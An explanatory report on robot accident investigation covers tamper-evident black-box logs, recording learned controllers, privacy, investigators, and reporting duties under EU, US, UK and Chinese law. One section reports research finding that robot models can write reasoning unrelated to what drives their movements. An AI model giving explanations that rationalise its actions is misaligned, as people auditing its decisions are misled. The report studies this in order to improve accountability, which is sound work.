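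A 32-bit code would be enough to detect accidental damage, since a randomly damaged record would pass the check about once in 4.3 billion cases. Even if a robot wrote ten records a second and all of them were damaged, one would go undetected only about every 14 years. The inconsistency matters more because two companies could shorten the 64-bit code differently and be unable to check each other's logs.

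A bigger problem is that the checksum is not cryptographic, so anyone who can edit the log can delete the word "kick" and calculate a new checksum without leaving a trace. The company with the best access to the log may also have the most to lose from what it shows.

One way to expose tampering is to add to each record a cryptographic fingerprint of the record before it, so that changing an old record changes every later fingerprint. A company could still recalculate those fingerprints, so the robot should regularly send its latest one to an outsider, such as an insurer. A 32-byte fingerprint sent every minute adds up to only 46 kilobytes a day and reveals nothing about what the robot saw. The fingerprints would not help if the robot's software had sent false data to the recorder.

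### Recording a learned controller

The draft's decision field works well for a robot that follows written rules. If the robot's rule is to turn left when there is an obstacle on the right, it can accurately log "obstacle detected" as its reason for turning. A learned controller's decisions are harder to record because its calculations may not include any step that corresponds to a human-readable reason.

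Engineers can instead save everything the controller received, along with an exact copy of the controller. An investigator could then rerun the controller on the saved inputs and check that it produced the same movement. The investigator could also change one input at a time, for example by making the floor level, to see whether the foot would still have swung as wide. This applies the counterfactual test from why-because analysis to software. If a walking policy takes in 100 numbers of 4 bytes each, 50 times a second, its inputs fill about 1.7 gigabytes a day. A controller that works from video needs far more storage, so it may be practical to keep only the last few minutes. If the controller has a memory or makes random choices, the recorder has to save those too.

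Some newer robot models write out their reasoning before they act, but this may not solve the problem, because the reasoning may have little to do with the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes. The version with further training often steered better even where its reasoning was no better, or was worse, which suggests that the steering did not depend closely on the written reasoning. *ARC* (2026) similarly warns that a robot model can learn to produce suitable text while still choosing its actions from the camera image.

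A robot's written explanation can match its behaviour without giving the real reason for it. Suppose a robot writes "child ahead, so stop" and stops. The explanation fits, but the robot may have stopped because it mistook a shadow for a step. Foutter and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a faithful explanation must be consistent with what the robot saw and did, but a consistent explanation may still be a rationalisation. A stronger test than checking consistency is to change the stated reason, or remove the child from the picture, and see whether the robot behaves differently.

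Training can reduce the problem. When Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for consistent reasoning, it responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to altered scenes with rare events. The method in *ARC* makes the part of the model that chooses movements attend more to the reasoning text. Neither method makes the text reliable evidence of why a robot moved. A log should therefore record whether a reason came from a rule or a language model, and whether the robot produced it before or after it moved, which the draft's decision field does not do.

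### Keeping the log after an accident

The draft has no way to lock the log after an accident. If the robot keeps running, it will eventually overwrite the evidence, as the cockpit recorder did in San Francisco. With a week of storage, the record of the accident would be gone if a family asked for the log on the tenth day.

A robot could automatically lock a copy of its records when it falls, hits something unexpectedly or receives an emergency stop. It also needs a button that does this for accidents it doesn't detect. The button should be easy for a bystander to find, because the operator's staff may have a reason not to press it. False alarms would only use some storage.

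Switching the robot off also stops the overwriting, but recent data may be lost if it is still in memory that needs power. Carmakers told NHTSA that they might need larger capacitors to save 20 seconds of data if a crash cuts the electricity. A robot's recorder needs a small reserve of power for the same reason.

### Privacy and access

A robot that takes a picture every second collects 86,400 pictures a day, many of them inside somebody's home. Even without pictures, a record of its position can reveal when a person gets up at night. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to work out how to keep this data private. The 2022 draft does not address privacy. When Winfield published it, he acknowledged that it was incomplete and covered only the data and its format.

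Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) disagreed about storing personal data. Some saw it as a way to make patients safer and others as surveillance, though it can be both. *Embodied AI* (2025) calls for standards that require black boxes, but warns that these would also give data thieves a new target.

Keeping pictures for only ten minutes would reduce the danger, but someone who falls may lie undiscovered for hours. A day is a reasonable compromise in a home, provided that the recorder encrypts the pictures and nobody can open them unless there has been an accident. Joint positions reveal much less, so the robot can keep them longer. A sensible minimum might look like this:

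| What to record | How often | How long to keep it | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands from people, and who or what was in control | At every change | Three months | Did the controller press "kick"? |
| Commanded and actual joint positions | Ten times a second | Three months | Did the leg go farther than the software intended? |
| Pictures | Once a second | One day, unless locked | Where was the child standing? |
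| Inputs to a learned controller | At every decision | Ten minutes, unless locked | Would it have moved differently on a level floor? |
| Software versions and safety settings | At every change | The robot's lifetime | Had somebody switched off a limit? |

For the simple robot in the earlier example, three months of readings and one day of pictures need about 20 gigabytes.

The rules for cars are a poor guide to who should be allowed to read a robot's log. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, who is often the person injured in the crash. The owner of a performing robot is more likely to be the museum or rental firm that the injured person wants to sue, so a rule based only on ownership would let that firm or museum control the evidence.

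Courts can sometimes order a company to disclose a robot's log, but only if the log still exists. One solution would be to give an independent body a sealed copy soon after the accident. The injured person could then ask for the part of the log covering the minutes around the accident, without seeing what the robot recorded in other people's homes.

### When the decision came from a server

A recorder inside the robot may miss decisions made elsewhere. Winkle and colleagues asked in 2020 what counts as part of an assistance robot that relies on sensors around the home. The question is harder when a language model on a company's servers chooses the robot's actions. The robot can record the instruction it received, but not how the model produced it.

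The server therefore needs a log as well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers, and the businesses using their systems, keep activity logs and other information for investigators. The robot and the server should give each request the same number. Otherwise, if their clocks differ by two seconds, an instruction could appear to come after the movement it caused.

The developer should also keep old versions of its model. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), organisations often cannot work out afterwards which version was in use or who approved it. The paper proposes a tamper-evident record of these decisions, from the choice of a model to its use. *AUDITA* describes a more ambitious successor to the ethical black box for systems that involve several parties. Its certified record is meant to help determine each party's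 share in causing the harm, which is much harder than keeping an accurate log.

### Have laws or manufacturers adopted it?

No law seems to require an ethical black box in social robots. The closest law is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The text published by the Council of the EU requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software and to be able to show which safety software they have installed. A log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also record data about safety-related decisions made by software, which must be kept for one year.

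This would cover several of the 2022 draft's gaps, but the logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The regulation does not give an injured person a right to see them. It also does not require logs of the joint positions and pictures that would show how the accident happened, unless these count as data about a safety decision. The rules may not cover home robots at all if they count as household appliances, which the 2021 proposal excluded in many cases, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*.

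By May 2022, the researchers had built model recorders for two research robots, e-puck and MIRO. They said in The Next Web (2022) that they hoped the recorder would become standard in robots of every make. Winfield promised further versions of the draft, but none seems to have appeared since version 0.1. Some companies may keep detailed logs without announcing it.

The technical obstacles are fairly small. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) cites an estimate that 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 used at least one part of the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that connects a robot's programs. ROS can already produce log messages in a standard form, and the paper uses language models to turn them into explanations of faults. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects questions from users to help engineers decide what to log. Both papers are mainly about helping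 people understand and repair robots. A log for that purpose, unlike one for investigators, does not need protection against tampering by the robot's manufacturer.

American carmakers adopted event data recorders without a general legal duty to fit them. NHTSA's rules apply only to cars that have one, but a road-safety group told the agency that more than 99% of vehicles do. Adoption was easier because a car's airbag system already needed much of the same data. A robot's controller also has the joint positions and commands already, so the main extra work is to store them safely and let the right people read them.

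## Who should investigate, and should accidents have to be reported?

A robot's log helps an injured person's family only if somebody has the power to demand it and the skill to read it. No country seems to have an agency for accidents with social robots. The official a family should call depends on where the robot was, and for many accidents, nobody has to report them to the authorities.

### Whom can a family call?

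In England, the answer as of December 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Place | Who can act | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Home | The council's trading standards officers and the national Office for Product Safety and Standards, which can test products and take unsafe ones off the market | They check whether a product is safe to sell and seldom reconstruct one family's accident |
| Shop, restaurant or private museum | The council's health and safety inspectors, who can enter, collect evidence and prosecute | Experience with robots |
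| Care home | The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care and can prosecute care providers | Authority over the robot's manufacturer |
| School | The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace-safety regulator | Time, since it investigates only a small share of the accidents it hears about |
| Factory or warehouse | HSE | Much experience with robots that learn |

Winfield and colleagues doubted in 2020 that either CQC or HSE had the expertise to investigate a robot. The doubt is more serious for CQC, whose inspectors mostly judge the quality of care, than for HSE, which has machinery specialists and its own laboratory.

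Winfield and colleagues also wrote that in other settings a family could only contact the manufacturer. That overlooks the product-safety officials. But they do not have to explain an accident to the person it injured, so the family may still depend on what bidt's blog post calls the manufacturer's goodwill to get an explanation.

Rose, who fell in her flat in the imaginary case, would be especially hard to help. The CQC regulates care rather than housing, so it might have no role if nobody was providing her with personal care. Trading standards could examine the robot, and a safety inspector could ask about the cleaner's instructions. But a lost connection, disinfectant and a forgotten bracelet together caused her robot to fail, and no official would clearly be responsible for investigating all three.

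Care homes, unlike shopping malls, have a "duty of candour". They must tell a seriously harmed resident or the family what happened, apologise, and say what further inquiries they will make. If somebody dies in an accident, a coroner normally holds an inquest, where the family can question witnesses. The coroner cannot decide who is liable, but can write to a manufacturer about a continuing danger, and the manufacturer must reply within 56 days. English law therefore provides better ways to find out what happened in a fatal accident than in one that breaks a child's teeth.

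A family in China can complain to the market regulator, which handles consumer disputes and product safety. But no official finding has become public in the Xiangyang case.

### What aviation does differently

Britain set up the first national air accident investigation agency in 1915. International rules later separated such investigations from blame and liability. The investigators are independent of airlines and manufacturers, and also of the regulator, because its rules or inspections may have contributed to the crash.

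Lessons from air accident investigations are meant to reach everyone who could have the same accident. Winfield and colleagues quote the aviation industry's motto, "anybody's accident is everybody's accident", and hope that robot manufacturers will share data in the same spirit. In the EU, an organisation that receives a safety recommendation from air accident investigators has 90 days to say what it will do. It can reject the recommendation but must give reasons.

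National agencies do only a small part of this work. Airlines and hospitals each investigate hundreds or thousands of minor incidents and near misses a year, usually within days or weeks. Their safety staff work separately from line managers, who generally cannot use the findings to discipline anyone. A robot-rental business with two employees cannot copy this arrangement, because the investigator would be either the controller or the controller's boss. Small operators would need outside help, perhaps from the manufacturer or an insurer.

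The bidt post suggests that air accident investigations also help people emotionally, by making a disaster easier to understand and giving the public some closure. This is plausible, though people may trust aircraft mainly because they rarely crash. The need for understanding and closure would also explain why a confidential payment can leave a family dissatisfied even if the amount is fair.

### Testimony for prevention, evidence for the injured

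Suppose a controller tells an investigator that he had never practised the routine and that his manager had told him to start anyway. That admission could lead to better training at every museum that uses the robot. It could also win the injured child's lawsuit and get the controller fired. If he expects the investigator to pass it on, he may say only that the robot malfunctioned.

England's High Court faced this problem after a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham airshow in August 2015, killing 11 people. The police asked for material held by the air accident investigators. In 2016, the court let them have film from cockpit cameras but not the pilot's statements to the investigators. The judges feared that disclosing such statements would discourage people from speaking openly after future accidents.

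The same division would work well for robots. A court could give the family the robot's log, since the joint sensor data has already been recorded, and keep the controller's interview confidential, since fear of a lawsuit can change what a controller says. The main risk is that manufacturers would respond by recording less, so the law would have to set a minimum for what robots must record.

Confidentiality would cover only what the controller said in the interview. The family's lawyer could still call him as a witness and ask for his training records. But if he changed his story, the family would never know, and this drawback is greater when the robot has no log.

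A second question is whether a court may use the investigator's report as evidence. American law bars the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, from lawsuits for damages, but allows its investigators' factual reports. English courts have been more willing to let claimants use such reports. In 2014, the Court of Appeal let the family of a passenger killed in a vintage biplane crash rely on the official accident report in their claim against the pilot.

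The English approach seems better for robots. As in Chaozhou, most claims are too small to cover an expert's fee, so the official report may be the only technical evidence a family can afford. Companies would probably argue harder over the report's wording, but keeping interviews confidential would still protect individual witnesses.

Another solution is to hold two inquiries, one for safety and one for blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

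The safety inquiry revealed far more about Uber's part in the death than a trial of the driver alone would have. But the criminal case still focused on the person nearest the controls, a pattern Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Two full inquiries are also expensive, so they make sense after a death but would be excessive after a minor injury such as a bruised forehead.

### Which accidents must somebody report already?

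Several general laws already require reports of some robot accidents. In Britain, a business must report a work-related accident if a member of the public goes straight from the scene to hospital for treatment. The Xiangyang kick would probably have qualified under this rule. A business must report a near miss only if it is a listed event, such as the collapse of lifting equipment, although Winfield and colleagues say that operators would have to report near misses with workplace robots too. If a robot clipped a chair just after a child had left it, the business would not have to report it.

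HSE has estimated that employers report only around half of the non-fatal injuries to employees that the law requires them to report. A restaurant may be even less likely to report an injury to a customer, since the customer goes home and the staff may never hear that their wrist was broken.

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer must notify the authorities without undue delay if its product causes an accident that kills someone or seriously harms their health. Importers and shops that learn of such an accident must tell the manufacturer. The regulation covers a robot dog sold to families, but probably not a humanoid sold only to businesses.

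In American law, the duty to report depends on a defect rather than an accident. Manufacturers, importers and sellers of consumer products must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard. They may have to report before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage over the European rule. But a company that blames the controller may conclude that its robot has no defect to report. Families can submit their own reports to a public website, SaferProducts.gov, where the manufacturer can add comments.

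China's recall rules, in force since 2020, give companies two working days to report a consumer product that has caused or may cause death or serious injury. The rules probably do not cover a humanoid robot bought by a museum, because a museum is not a consumer. Separate rules on accidents at businesses require prompt reports to local officials, but investigations under those rules, unlike aviation investigations, are also meant to find and punish those responsible.

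According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. If criminals break into the software of a humanoid robot sold in the EU, its manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities, but an injury at a show may go unreported if the robot simply kicked too far.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

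The EU's AI Act contains the reporting duty closest to what is needed for robot accidents. The duty applies to AI systems legally classified as "high-risk". In July 2026, the EU changed the Act's dates and its treatment of robots.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or serious harm to their health. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or operator learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that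 does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause. That rule would be useful after a robot accident, because a routine software update could otherwise erase the best evidence. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

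Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems to have almost no practical effect yet. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Lawmakers delayed these rules partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

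The July change also means that the article no longer applies directly to machinery, which includes most social robots. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will go into an annex on how to design and build safe machines, where a duty to notify officials after an accident would be unusual. Until the Commission writes the requirements, it will be unclear exactly who must report what.

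Even then, many robots may fall outside the duty. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives two conditions for AI in products to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and the law must require the product to undergo an outside safety assessment or an equivalent check against official standards. The draft's broad reading of "safety component" includes software whose failure would endanger people, even if its purpose is convenience, so the software that keeps a humanoid upright could easily qualify.

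The second condition is much harder to meet, because the Machinery Regulation mainly reserves outside assessment for safety software with "self-evolving behaviour". The likely results are uneven:

| Robot | When Article 73 or its equivalent could apply |
|---|---|
| Companion robot that infers emotions from faces | From 2 December 2027, because emotion recognition is on the list of sensitive uses |
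| Robot toy whose safety software makes it high-risk | From 2 August 2028 |
| Humanoid that keeps learning to detect people and stops for them | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Humanoid that repeats a fixed dance and cannot detect anyone | Probably never |

As the last two rows show, a manufacturer that adds a learning child detector may perversely take on a reporting duty that it might avoid by letting the robot kick without detecting anyone. For the companion robot, the duty would cover harm caused by its emotion software, for example when it fails to recognise distress, but probably not a collision caused by its wheels.

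Older designs get a further exemption. A company that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without taking on the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A high-risk robot toy first sold in July 2028 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 with no duty to report under Article 73.

Article 73 also leaves out near misses and does not give an injured person the right to see the report. In a notice about the draft guidance on the article, the European Commission said it wanted to align reporting with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework. Common definitions would help researchers combine data from different countries if the authorities publish enough reports.

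### What reports on automated cars have produced

Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies originally had one day to report serious crashes, but NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in June 2025.

The first results show that such reports are useful but easy to misread. By May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems, of which 273 involved Teslas. But Tesla had many more such cars on the road, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while some competitors might learn of a crash only if a customer complained. The higher count therefore did not prove that Teslas were more dangerous. Robot accident reports would have the same problem, because a manufacturer whose humanoids transmit their logs would report more accidents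 than one that never hears from its customers.

The order also gave NHTSA a way to punish companies for concealing details they could otherwise have withheld. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled 950 cars to correct their software and in 2024 agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports.

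Britain has chosen to use inspectors as well as reports. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. They can enter premises and demand information, and their purpose is to reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. These inspectors are a good legal model for robots, although they would not cover a humanoid robot in a mall. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. No inspector seems to have published an investigation yet, so there is no record from which to judge how well they work.

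### A branch, a new agency or a database?

Winfield and colleagues propose that regulators such as the CQC and HSE set up their own branches to investigate robot accidents. This is the cheapest way to get investigators with legal powers, because the regulators already have offices, lawyers and rights of entry. But a country has few robot specialists, and dividing them among several regulators could leave each with only one.

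An investigation branch also has trouble criticising its parent body. If CQC inspectors had approved of a care home's use of its robot, CQC's investigators would have to say their colleagues had missed the danger. In July 2025 the British government backed a plan to move England's health-care safety investigators into CQC, which raises the same concern.

A separate agency would be more independent but might have little to do. If it cost 1 million a year and investigated 25 accidents annually, each investigation would cost 40,000, far more than the compensation for most injuries in known accidents. The agency could still be worthwhile if its findings were used to improve many robots. For example, 50,000 robots with an injury rate of one per thousand robots a year would cause 50 injuries annually. If one finding led to an update that halved that rate, it would prevent 25 injuries a year.

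Investigators should probably choose cases by how much others could learn from them, as well as by how badly someone was hurt. A small national unit that any regulator could call would suit the present number of accidents better than a full agency or several branches. It could hire specialists for particular cases and be based with the air accident investigators or the new vehicle inspectors, who already keep safety investigations separate from decisions about blame.

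Voluntary databases cost even less. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor have collected many of the known robot accidents, which no government seems to have done. But they rely on press reports, and the people who run them cannot demand logs or question witnesses, so the databases are more useful for finding accidents than for explaining them.

Voluntary reporting of near misses works better when the people who report them have something to gain. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. It removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots have less reason to fear reporting to it. A controller whose robot nearly hit a child could report it through a similar system without telling his employer.

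Even poor reporting of near misses can reveal a fault sooner than better reporting of injuries. Suppose a fault shared by 2,000 robots injures two people and causes 60 near misses a year. If operators report half of the injuries but only a tenth of the near misses, a regulator receives one injury report and six near-miss reports a year. If three reports were enough to suggest a pattern, the regulator could spot it in about six months from near-miss reports, but would need about three years with injury reports alone.

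Reporting minor events can become routine, as it has in hospitals. Around 2019, staff in England's National Health Service were reporting more than 2 million safety incidents a year, and only about one in 40 involved moderate or severe harm or death. The drawback is the time it takes to read all the reports.

The Chinese scholar Zhang Li told People's Daily in October 2026 that humanoids in public places should be subject to accident reporting, entry conditions and safety assessments. In the same article, another scholar, Zheng Fei, called for rules on keeping accident data and for reviews of the whole process of making and running the robot. Experts who spoke to China Newsweek in August also wanted standard rental contracts and common training for controllers.

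Linking accident reports to entry conditions would help enforce the duty to report, since a venue could refuse a rental company that had hidden an accident. But companies would also have a reason to hide accidents if each report could lose them their next booking. Regulators can reduce that incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than an honestly reported accident. They can also compare the number of reports with hospital records, because an operator that never reports an accident may be hiding them rather than avoiding them.

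Reporting need not be a large burden on small firms. A rental company could fill in a short form on a phone whenever someone needed medical treatment, and the manufacturer could supply the technical details from the robot's log. For minor contacts and emergency stops, a monthly count would be enough. The company should also report on the same form how many hours its robots worked near people, which would take a minute or two and which researchers need to calculate an injury rate.
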